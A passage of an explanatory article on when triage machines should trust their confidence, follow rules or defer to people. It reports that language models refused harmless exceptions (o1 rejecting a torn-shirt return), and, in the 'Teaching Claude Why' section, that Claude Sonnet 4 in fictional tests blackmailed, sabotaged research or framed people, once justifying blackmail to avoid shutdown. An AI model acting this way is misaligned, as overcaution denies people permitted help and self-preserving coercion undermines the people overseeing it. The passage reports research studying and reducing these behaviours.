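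That result makes sense for a patient unlike almost anyone in the records. But the builder needs to know the weights, and the same signs must still mean what they used to. In an outbreak, the weights have to depend on the right answer rather than the recorded signs, so the builder needs to know the new share of patients who are emergencies. Neither version helps with the chemical leak, because those patients have the same recorded signs as asthma patients and so receive ordinary weights.

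Another repair adjusts the method as results come in. The system starts with a target miss rate of 10% and changes it after each patient:

new target = old target + γ × (0.10 − miss).

"Miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 if it didn't, and γ controls the speed of adjustment. If γ is 0.01, a miss lowers the target by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a success raises the target by 0.001. These changes balance when the system misses one patient in ten, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% however the population changes. This result doesn't assume exchangeability.

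But the approach can be slow. With these settings, the mathematics guarantees a miss rate within about 9 percentage points of the goal after 1,000 patients, and within 1 point after 10,000. The method also needs the right answer soon after each decision, but a hospital may never learn what happened to the people it sent home. Because the guarantee covers only the average miss rate, the system could miss every patient from the leak and offset those misses with overcautious sets the following month.

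### Confidence from a language model

The easiest way to get a confidence figure from a language model is to ask for a percentage along with the answer. A builder can also ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree in meaning. A builder with access to the model's internals can use the probability the model gives each word as it writes. If a model gives each of ten words a probability of 90%, the whole answer has a probability of only 35%, so researchers often adjust for length.

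Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions*, tested stated confidence in 12 models. They took 655 multiple-choice questions from 2023 licensing exams in five medical specialties and had GPT-4 rephrase each one twice, which made 1,965. For every question, each model chose an answer and divided 100% of confidence between the four options. Four of the models show the range of results:

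| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Less accurate models tended to be more confident (correlation −0.40). Across all 12 models, average confidence was 76.1% for right answers and 74.4% for wrong ones. A hospital could correct GPT-4o's general underconfidence by adding about 11 points to every confidence score, but this would not help separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

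These models date from 2024 or earlier, and some newer ones do better on ordinary questions. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time with an average confidence of 81%, and its expected calibration error was 0.04. The researchers then replaced the right answer to each question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, but its average confidence was still 69%, and its calibration error rose to 0.60.

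The altered test is slightly unfair because the questions still contained enough information to work out the missing answer, but it clearly shows that a model with good average calibration can become badly overconfident when the questions change. GPT-4o chose the new option more often (38%), but it also gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on 43% of the questions, compared with 19% for GPT-5.

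The researchers also added warnings that the clinical details might be incomplete, which lowered confidence by a few points at most. They count this as a failure, but there was little reason for confidence to fall, since the warnings removed no information and accuracy hardly changed.

Models that report the same confidence can differ in accuracy. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) had models read values from pictures of charts and tables. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98%, but Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 was also right 97% of the time, with an average confidence of 89%. A hospital that replaces one model with another therefore has to recheck any confidence threshold it uses.

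Other signals don't reliably solve the problem. Agreement between repeated answers measures consistency, and a model that has learned a mistake can repeat it every time. The models Chandak and colleagues tested, for example, were no less consistent on the dilemmas that divided physicians. A model's internal probabilities can also differ from its stated confidence. On the altered questions, LLaMA-3-8B stated an average confidence of 97% but gave its chosen option an average probability of 28%, which was much closer to its accuracy of 16%. But companies don't always make these probabilities available, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not obtain them for GPT-5.

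### Why scoring rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers' own tests encourage models to produce plausible falsehoods, known as hallucinations. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular tests examined in the paper scored answers only as right or wrong.

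Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions. One answers "I don't know" to the remaining 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right, and scores 70. If each wrong answer lost the model a point, the cautious model would still score 60, but the guesser would score 40.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

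*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points, and one of 90% means a penalty of 9. The penalty is a cost ratio, so the right figure depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues accept this, but consider it more important to state some threshold openly than to find the ideal one.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* identifies another cause of errors besides scoring. Some facts, such as the birthdays of people who are not famous, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the paper predicts that a model that has learned only to predict text will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The paper's point about scoring explains why later training doesn't teach models to leave such questions unanswered.

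### Questions that have no answer

A patient's message can leave out the fact that decides the case, and then the best reply is a question or an admission that the model can't tell. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models recognise such situations. In one example, an owner asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, for reasons such as missing details, a false premise or the lack of a known answer. Another language model judged the replies and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

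None of the 20 models did well on every set of questions. They abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with unknown answers, but almost never on MediQ, a set of medical questions. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from, even on mathematics and science. Their written reasoning often included doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally detect that a problem can't be solved but don't state this.

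Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one family of models through its stages of training. Abstention generally improved in the early stages and fell after the stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers. This fits the argument about scoring, although the evidence comes from a single family. Instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention without causing many needless refusals.

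The models in that study date from early 2025 or before, but the weakness persisted into 2026. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) again found that reasoning models abstained less well than their counterparts without reasoning training. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models on instructions for robots. When the object was missing from the scene, the models abstained 41% of the time. When the instruction could have meant more than one object, they abstained only 2.6% of the time, and setting GPT-5.4 to reason for longer made it abstain less.

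The newest models differ widely in how cautious they are. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. In December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest net score, 67, with 79% of its answers correct. These figures imply that about 12% were wrong, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it didn't get right. For Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, this rate was only 4%. New versions can also be less cautious than old ones. The Decoder reports that this rate rose by 14 points, to 50%, in Claude Opus 5.

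A model can also abstain far too often. In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) asked five models about financial facts from January to September 2026, some of them too recent for the models' training data. When GPT-6 Astra had to choose one of four options, it was right 53.8% of the time. When "I don't know" was also allowed, it gave that answer 96.4% of the time and was right on 98.4% of the rest. Guessing would have produced 25%, so the model evidently had useful knowledge about many of the questions it declined. Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a right answer earns one point and declining earns none, declining almost everything scores better than answering everything once a wrong answer loses more than about 1.1 points. A triage machine that behaved like this would make very few mistakes but leave nearly all the decisions to the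 nurses.

Training models on uncertain medical cases can help them recognise when they have too little evidence. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, trained four models on hospital notes labelled by whether they contained enough evidence for a diagnosis. Before this training, the best model scored 0.06 out of 1 for recognising notes with too little evidence. Afterwards, the four scored between 0.59 and 0.66 on diseases they had trained on. On six diseases missing from the training data, they averaged 0.47, compared with 0.05 for models without this training. Much of the improvement therefore carried over to new diseases, but the models still missed many notes with too little evidence.

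## Deciding when a rule should give way

People sometimes override a machine or a written rule, replacing its decision with their own. One reason to override a machine is that its confidence is low. A doctor may also have reason to override a high-confidence answer, because the doctor has information about the patient that the machine lacks. Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about how often people should override such decisions, and the argument began with formulas much simpler than today's models.

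### Formulas against clinicians

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple formulas and found that the formulas usually did as well or better. Many formulas only counted the factors for and against a diagnosis, according to Behavioral Scientist's *Simple Heuristics That Make Algorithms Smart*. The most complicated used regression, which gives each factor the weight that best fits past cases. The same article describes a 2000 review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 studies that compared formulas with expert judgement in medicine and psychiatry. The formulas did better in 63 studies, the experts did better in 8, and they tied in 65.

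Much of the formulas' advantage comes from consistency. When nine radiologists judged the same stomach ulcers on separate occasions, they contradicted themselves about 20% of the time. A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, which is why Goldberg's formulas outperformed the clinicians they were modelled on. A formula can outperform clinical judgement even without the best weights, as Robyn Dawes showed in 1979.

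This is strong evidence about familiar cases. But Behavioral Scientist notes that most of these comparisons took place in stable conditions with at least some past data, so no sudden change could make the formula unreliable.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described the best-known exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. Nobody sensible would keep to the 90%, however good the formula's record. Past cases can't show how much a broken leg matters, because hardly any of them involved one. The beta-blocker is the same kind of fact for the heart-rate rule.

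Meehl still thought that people should overrule a formula very rarely, because someone who is free to look for broken legs will find too many. Suppose a triage rule is right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 10 of its 100 errors are true broken legs. A nurse corrects all ten, but also reverses the rule for 50 ordinary patients after mistakenly seeing a broken leg. The rule is right for about 91% of ordinary patients, so these 50 reversals spoil about 45 good decisions and correct about 5 bad ones. Overall accuracy falls from 90% to 87%. To do better than the rule while still catching all ten broken legs, the nurse could reverse it for at most about 12 ordinary patients.

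Defenders of discretion can reply that a rule with no exceptions is certain to get the ten cases wrong. They can also point out that broken-leg cases don't occur at a steady rate. If a chemical leak raised the number from 10 to 100, the same nurse, still making 50 mistakes, would get about 60 more decisions right than the rule. A record of bad overrides from an ordinary year is therefore weak evidence about how well overrides would work in an emergency.

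The calculation also treats both kinds of error as equally bad. Suppose instead that a missed emergency counts as 10 units of harm and a needless referral as 1. Suppose also that every override sends a patient to hospital, and that the ten correct overrides are emergencies the rule would have sent home. Those ten now prevent 100 units of harm and the 50 mistaken ones cause at most 50, so the nurse does more good than harm. But to keep someone at home against the rule's advice, the nurse would have to be more than 91% sure that there was no emergency. A hospital that weighs the errors this way could reasonably let nurses refer anyone they are worried about, but restrict their freedom to send patients home.

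### What happened when people could override

Field studies can measure how often people mistake an ordinary case for an exception to a rule, and bail decisions provide some of the best data. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law directs these judges to release most defendants before trial while limiting misconduct, which means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. A scoring tool uses facts such as age and past convictions to recommend release or detention. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, the judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

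Simply counting misconduct would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so will see more of it even if their judgement is excellent. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared this with releasing the 80% who had the lowest risk scores.

Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so nobody knew what they would have done if released. The researchers estimated this from the cases of lenient judges, who release nearly all low-scoring defendants. Because the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, lenient and strict judges had similar defendants. The behaviour of those whom lenient judges released therefore gives a good idea of what those whom strict judges detained would have done.

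On average, the overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, about 15% of the usual rate. When they overrode the tool, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

The better judges had about as much experience as the others, and they overrode the tool about as often and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information the tool lacked. The weaker judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they placed more importance on demographic factors such as race, and less on mental health, drug use and money, than the better judges did.

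Pressure to perform well doesn't seem to help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, but defendants' misconduct hardly changed.

Employers have had similar results. In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced the test, which matters to these firms because a typical worker leaves after 99 days.

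The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a lower-rated applicant but not a higher-rated one. Managers with different applicants have different opportunities to do this, so the researchers divided the number of exceptions by the largest number possible. Suppose a manager with two jobs to fill hires one of two yellow (lower-rated) applicants and one of three green (higher-rated) ones. That makes two exceptions, because the manager hired a yellow applicant instead of either of the two remaining greens. Hiring both yellows and no greens would have made six, so the manager's exception rate is 2/6, or 33%. The average rate across groups of applicants was 22%.

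Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with about 6% shorter employment, or roughly six days for a typical worker. Some greens were passed over at first but hired at the same location in a later month. They stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them but only 4% longer than the yellows, and the 4% estimate is uncertain.

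The firms' data didn't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have been yellow applicants hired after green applicants turned the job down. The result held when the researchers looked only at groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, so this explanation is less likely. They also found no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive but left early. But they warn that managers' private impressions may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

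The same caution applies to using these studies for triage. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, whereas a nurse can examine the patient and ask questions. The judges also never learned what the people they detained would have done, so they got little of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. The medical evidence is more mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite one study in which most departures from the guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification, and another in which physicians and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other people did, perhaps because they knew more.

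Banning all overrides would have improved the average result in the bail courts, but it would also have stopped the 10% of judges who did better than the tool from overriding it. The alternative is to restrict only the people whose overrides do harm, which requires a lot of data on each person. The bail judges had about 610 cases each and overrode the tool in about 110 of them. A hospital with far fewer overrides per nurse would have trouble distinguishing skill from luck. The next problem is to establish whether the people who override well have information that the machine lacks.

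### Why nobody can list the exceptions in advance

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that discretion is necessary because nobody can write a rule that already contains every justified exception. His example was a rule that bans vehicles from a park. It clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to a child's electric toy car. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why such unclear cases arise. People who write rules can't foresee every combination of facts, so they also haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't imagine, such as how much peace in the park they would give up to let children play. The first reason is the limited awareness that Steele and Stefánsson describe. The second means that the cost ratio is also undecided, so more facts alone would not settle the case.

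Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that a rule could go wrong even when its words were clear. A working army truck mounted in the park as a war memorial is certainly a vehicle, but banning it would not serve the rule's purpose. Fuller's kind of case is harder for a machine than Hart's because the truck fits the rule exactly, whereas an unclear word may at least lower the machine's confidence.

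The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that when conditions are uncertain or data are scarce, simple rules often work better than longer ones that consider more factors to handle unforeseen cases. One of his examples is a method called Take the Best, which compares two options one fact at a time, starting with the most informative, and stops at the first difference. To guess which of two schools has the higher dropout rate, it picks the one with lower attendance, and it checks the next fact only if attendance is the same. Behavioral Scientist describes a competition in which researchers tested Take the Best and other simple methods against regression on 20 prediction problems, from school dropouts to the fertility of fish. Take the Best either won or did at least as well, depending on how the researchers set up the contest.

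Ignoring information can improve a method because every weight in a formula is an estimate. After 30 cases of a new illness, doctors may know that low blood oxygen is a worse sign than old age, but they can't know that it is exactly 2.7 times as bad. A formula fitted to those 30 patients will still include a precise figure, which will partly reflect who happened to fall ill first. The Take the Best method needs only a ranking of the facts by importance, which is easier to get right from a small sample.

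This supports using simple rules early in an outbreak, but it doesn't solve the broken-leg problem. Take the Best stops at the first difference it finds, so it would ignore a decisive fact further down the list. Its simplicity may still help the people who use it. A nurse who knows that a rule considers only oxygen, age and temperature can easily see that it has ignored the patient's beta-blocker. This would be much harder to see with a model that combines a hundred inputs.

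### How language models treat exceptions

Language models can in principle consider any fact written down, so they might handle exceptions better than a formula. DosSantos DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2026), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, tested this with ten everyday scenarios. Each had a stated policy and a request to break it, at one of six levels of severity. In one scenario, a friend who is baking a birthday cake asks you to buy flour but not to pay more than $10. The cheapest flour in the shop costs between $10.01 and $25, depending on the level. The researchers asked 303 people in the United States for a yes-or-no decision and a reason in every scenario, with the level chosen at random. They put the same questions to 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

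At $10.01, 92.3% of people would buy the flour. People became stricter as the violation grew. For a pizza chain that delivers only within 10 miles, 59.6% accepted an order from a customer 0.01 miles beyond that limit, but 90.6% refused one from a customer 15 miles beyond it. The models mostly refused at every level of violation. OpenAI's models were significantly stricter than people in all 60 combinations of scenario and level, and Google's, which were the most flexible, were stricter in 48. Some refusals look absurd. When a customer wanted to return a shirt that had arrived torn, 72.7% of people agreed, but OpenAI's o1 refused on the grounds that the shirt was not in its original condition.

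These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently. But the results show that a model can have all the relevant facts and still apply the rule literally. Different instructions didn't help much. When the researchers told GPT-4o to judge by consequences, it still refused to buy the flour, saying the friend might be upset about the extra cent. Making GPT-4o-mini reason step by step reduced the average gap between its refusal rate and people's only from 45.3 to 40.6 percentage points.

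Fine-tuning had a larger effect. The researchers trained versions of two models on people's answers to one scenario at a time, using either the yes-or-no labels alone or the labels with people's explanations, which were usually a sentence or two. They then measured the average gap again:

| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Labels, tested on the same scenario | 29.3 | 16.2 |
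| Explanations, tested on the same scenario | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

Explanations worked much better than labels for GPT-4o, but slightly worse for Gemini. The comparison for GPT-4o is uneven because OpenAI's platform rejected some of the training data. Its labels came from 303 people in each of four scenarios, and its explanations from 50 people in each of five. Explanations did better with about a sixth of the answers per scenario, which suggests they are most useful when data are scarce. With 303 answers for every scenario, Gemini could apparently learn as much from the labels.

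The last row matters most for unfamiliar cases. A model trained on explanations about flour, for example, also came closer to people's decisions about loans and late essays. It could have done this just by saying yes more often. To check, the researchers compared the models' refusal rates at each level of severity with people's rates, rearranging people's rates across the levels in every possible order. The correct order gave the closest match, so the models had learned to take some account of how serious a violation was.

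Even so, DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues did not measure agreement with experts. Their participants were laypeople, and the researchers acknowledge that professionals might follow the rules more closely. Participants also had to answer yes or no, although someone in the shop could phone the friend. GPT-4o suggested telling the friend about the price, which is sensible when there is time. Matching a refusal rate also has the same drawback as copying a panel's spread of answers, because identical requests get different decisions. When the researchers removed the randomness from the fine-tuned models' answers, the models generally either always refused a given request or never did.

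### Training on reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found a similar benefit from explanations when they wanted a model to make fewer exceptions. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average. In one such failure, a model about to be shut down called blackmail "an ethical gray area" and noted that the stakes were high. In effect, it wrongly treated its situation as a broken leg, a special circumstance that excused it from an ordinary rule.

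The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted very similar temptations. This reduced the rate of bad behaviour only to 15%. They then used examples in which the AI also discussed the values behind its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. The actions were equally good in both sets, because the researchers had removed any example in which the AI gave in.

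A doctor's reasons might help distinguish between rules like the two that agreed on every past patient. The label "refer" fits the fever rule, the heart-rate rule and many others. If the doctor adds "his pulse is normal, but he takes a beta-blocker", most of those rules no longer fit, so the explanation makes up for some of the cases missing from the records.

The training examples didn't have to resemble the test. In another dataset, a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Training on this dataset reduced the bad behaviour to about 1%. Reaching that rate with examples similar to the test took 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment of its conduct. But when the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate was 19%,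 barely better than with no training.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the reasons themselves. To produce the better examples, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, including one to be open about its doubts and leave final decisions to people. The trained model may have picked up that attitude rather than learned from the reasons. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and they tested only Anthropic's models.

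What a model learns from examples can also depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents describing different principles, then gave both the same training in good behaviour. The models adopted different values in new situations. This suggests that two triage models could learn different lessons from the same set of doctors' decisions, and that a written account of the hospital's aims might influence which lesson a model learns.

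Seven months after the May results, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who had also found that training on cases close to the test improved the test score much more than it improved behaviour elsewhere. Some methods they tested carried over further, but that doesn't mean most training does.

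Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model trained on explanations will learn to write good ones, but they may not describe how it reached its decision. A builder should test whether the decision changes when the stated reason no longer applies. If a model says it referred the man because of his beta-blocker, it should give his normal pulse more weight once the drug is removed from his notes.

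### When strictness is the better policy

Some rules should hold even when an exception looks harmless. Before a blood transfusion, for example, staff check the patient's identity against the label on the blood, even when they know the patient well. Suppose a nurse who feels certain of the match is wrong once in 10,000 times, and giving the wrong blood is 100,000 times as bad as the two-minute delay of checking. The expected harm from skipping the check is then ten times that of the delay, so the nurse should check every time, even though the check will almost always turn out to have been unnecessary.

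The balance changes if the patient is bleeding to death, because a two-minute delay may do serious harm. Hospitals prepare for this by keeping blood that is safe for almost anyone and setting rules for when staff may use it. When people can foresee an exception, writing it into the rule is safer than leaving someone to improvise under pressure.

DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues suggest that strictness may also be preferable when an exception has serious legal consequences or affects many people besides the one asking. A further reason to make machines strict is that they make the same decision many times. A nurse who accepts a bad excuse lets one patient jump the queue, but if a triage chatbot accepts it, people can share the wording that worked, and the chatbot may accept it from everyone who copies it.

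A strict rule needs maintenance to stay reasonable. If nurses keep asking to override the heart-rate rule for patients on beta-blockers, the exception is no longer rare, and the builder should add the drug to the machine's inputs and check whether its decisions improve. For the exceptions that remain, the machine can follow the rule and report why the result looks wrong for the patient, as long as someone reads the report before the patient goes home.

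## Deciding when to pass a case to a person

If someone has to read every report before a patient goes home, a triage machine saves very little work. The builder needs a deferral rule that selects which cases a person should review. The simplest rule compares the time a person would spend on a case with the expected harm from the machine's mistakes.

### When a review is worth its cost

C. K. Chow derived a rule of this kind in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. Let *d* be the cost of passing a case to a person, on the scale where a needless referral costs 1 and a missed emergency costs *r*. Assume for now that the person never makes a mistake. A machine that decides for itself will choose the cheaper of its two options, which cost 1 − *p* and *p* × *r*. It should defer when both of them cost more than *d*:

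1 − *p* > *d* and *p* × *r* > *d*, which rearranges to *d*/*r* < *p* < 1 − *d*.

When *r* is 1, the machine defers whenever its confidence in its best answer is below 1 − *d*, which is the usual statement of Chow's rule. If *d*, the loss from a review, is 0.10, the machine defers below 90% confidence. When *r* is 5 and *d* is still 0.10, it defers on every patient whose chance of an emergency is between 2% and 90%. This includes a patient with a 5% chance, because the expected loss from sending them home is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, which is more than the loss from a review. A single 90% confidence threshold for both answers would send this patient home without a review, because the machine's confidence that they can stay at home is 95%.

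Real reviewers do make mistakes, so the cost of deferral also has to include the expected cost of the person's errors. For a patient with a 12% chance of an emergency and a cost ratio of 5, the options compare as follows:

| Who decides | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Machine refers the patient | 0.88 |
| Machine keeps the patient at home | 0.60 |
| Person who knows this kind of case | 0.10 for the review + 0.35 for errors = 0.45 |
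| Person to whom this kind of case is new | 0.10 for the review + 0.55 for errors = 0.65 |

The machine should defer to a reviewer who knows this kind of case, and otherwise keep the patient at home. The figure of 0.35 would be right for a reviewer who misses 29% of the emergencies among such patients and needlessly refers 20% of the others, since 0.12 × 0.29 × 5 + 0.88 × 0.20 = 0.35. If those rates rose to 55% and 25% on a new kind of case, the expected loss from the reviewer's errors would be 0.55. That is 0.05 lower than the machine's 0.60, but the review itself adds 0.10.

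The cost of a review can change during the day. If an outbreak fills the reviewer's queue, each extra case delays the others, as happened when a power cut left Waymo's driverless cars waiting for human help. If the cost of a review rises from 0.10 to 0.30, the total cost of using even the experienced reviewer is 0.65, and the machine should stop sending patients like this one for review.

The comparison also relies on the 12% being right. If the true chance is 30%, keeping the patient at home has an expected loss of 1.50 instead of 0.60. For unfamiliar patients, the machine's probabilities are most likely to be wrong and the reviewer's error rate is hardest to estimate.

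### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every review, but doctors judge some kinds of patient better than others. Learning to defer trains a system to predict these differences. Madras and colleagues introduced the approach in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed the standard training method in 2020. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes such a system as a classifier, which gives an answer, and a rejector, which decides whether to use that answer or ask the expert.

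Each training example contains the facts of a past case, the right answer and the expert's answer. The system loses a point for each wrong decision, whether the classifier or the expert made it. The best possible rejector therefore defers to the expert when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about the case.

Counting points directly doesn't give a computer a smooth target to improve on, so Mozannar and Sontag's method adds "defer" to the list of possible answers. The system divides 100% between all the options, and for each past patient the training penalty is

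−log(share of the right answer) − log(share of "defer"),

where the second term applies only if the expert was right about that patient. Among patients of one kind, suppose that "refer" is right for 60%, "stay at home" is right for 40%, and the expert is right about 80%. The penalty is lowest when the three shares are in the ratio 60 : 40 : 80, or about 33%, 22% and 44%. "Defer" has the largest share, so the system asks the expert. If the expert were right about only 50% of these patients, the shares would be 40%, 27% and 33%, and the system would refer the patient itself.

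This version counts all errors equally and ignores the expert's time. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) use a cost with two parts, one for each consultation and one added if the expert is wrong, much like the 0.10 and 0.35 above.

Unlike Chow's rule, the system can learn an expert's weaknesses. If a hospital's doctors often miss heart attacks in women, the system can learn to keep some of those cases, whereas Chow's rule would pass them to the doctors whenever the machine's confidence fell below a fixed threshold. Mou and colleagues report that the original version, by Madras and colleagues, improved both accuracy and fairness in this way.

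Learning to defer is weakest on unfamiliar cases because it has no examples of them. To compare the machine's accuracy with the doctor's, the system needs records of similar past patients, including the right answers and the doctor's decisions. For an unfamiliar patient, it has to estimate both accuracies from patients who differ in some important way. A doctor would probably be right about the man on the beta-blocker and wrong about the first patients from the chemical leak. The system has no records of either kind of patient, so it can't learn that deferral would help in the first case but not the second.

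The builder could add a detector of unfamiliar cases and pass every case it flags to a person. This assumes that people do better than the machine on those cases, but the reviewer with a total cost of 0.65 does not. An easy improvement is to ask the doctors which unusual kinds of patient they have treated, because the builder can't learn this from the training data.

### Experts who change or whom the system has never met

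Most of these systems also treat an expert's accuracy as constant. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms in a workshop, in which the share of healthy patients they correctly cleared fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. To follow such changes, their system records whether the expert's recent answers were right. Once in use, it can do this only for the cases it passes to the expert, so the record goes out of date if it stops passing cases on.

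In tests on everyday images, chest X-rays and hate speech, the system consistently beat versions that ignored time. The experts were simulated, although for the everyday images their performance varied in line with the records of real annotators. The method assumes that the task stays the same, including the mix of patients and what their signs mean. It could help a hospital notice that a radiologist is tired, but its assumptions would not hold during an outbreak.

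Dang and colleagues' system allows for experts who come and go and whose reliability changes. It learns while it works, but its feedback shows only whether the action it chose was right, so it has to try each action sometimes, including ones that currently look worse. They prove that, under certain assumptions, its average shortfall compared with the best fixed rule of a simple type shrinks at least as fast as one over the cube root of the number of cases. That can be slow, since cutting the guaranteed limit on the shortfall to a tenth takes a thousand times as many cases. A hospital using the system would also have to accept that it sometimes chooses at random whether to send a patient home.

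A system may also have to work with a doctor who was not part of its training. Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen (2025), in *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations*, train a model to summarise a person's strengths from a few past decisions with known answers. The model then predicts which other cases this person would get right, and these predictions are used in place of the missing training data. In the hardest version of one test, the model had only 20 decisions from each expert, two for each category of image. With more decisions, the resulting system quickly came close to the performance of one trained on the experts' complete answers.

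The ten experts in that test were artificial and unusually easy to summarise. Each was always right about roughly 80% of the categories and always wrong about the others. A real doctor's errors are less consistent, and 20 decisions about familiar illnesses are very little evidence of how that doctor would handle a new one.

### Testing whether experts know something extra

An expert who is less accurate than the machine can still be worth asking if the expert has side information, meaning relevant information missing from the machine's inputs. Suppose the machine gives every patient in a group a 12% chance of an emergency, but half have no chance and half have a 24% chance, and a nurse can tell which is which by looking at them. An unnecessary referral counts as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of 5. The nurse sends the first half home with no loss and refers the others with an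 expected loss of 0.76, which averages 0.38 across the group. Adding 0.10 for the review gives 0.48, compared with 0.60 if the machine sends everyone home. If the nurse could see nothing that the machine couldn't, the lowest possible expected loss would still be 0.60, and the review would add 0.10 without improving the decision.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for side information and applies it to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. The score leaves out whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely.

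The researchers paired patients who matched on all nine facts. They then looked for pairs where the doctors had admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two turned out to need hospital care. Doctors with no information beyond the nine facts should admit the patient who needed care in about half of these pairs. Of 1,000 pairs, 44 met these conditions, and the doctors had admitted the right patient in 42 of them. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is less than one in ten billion.

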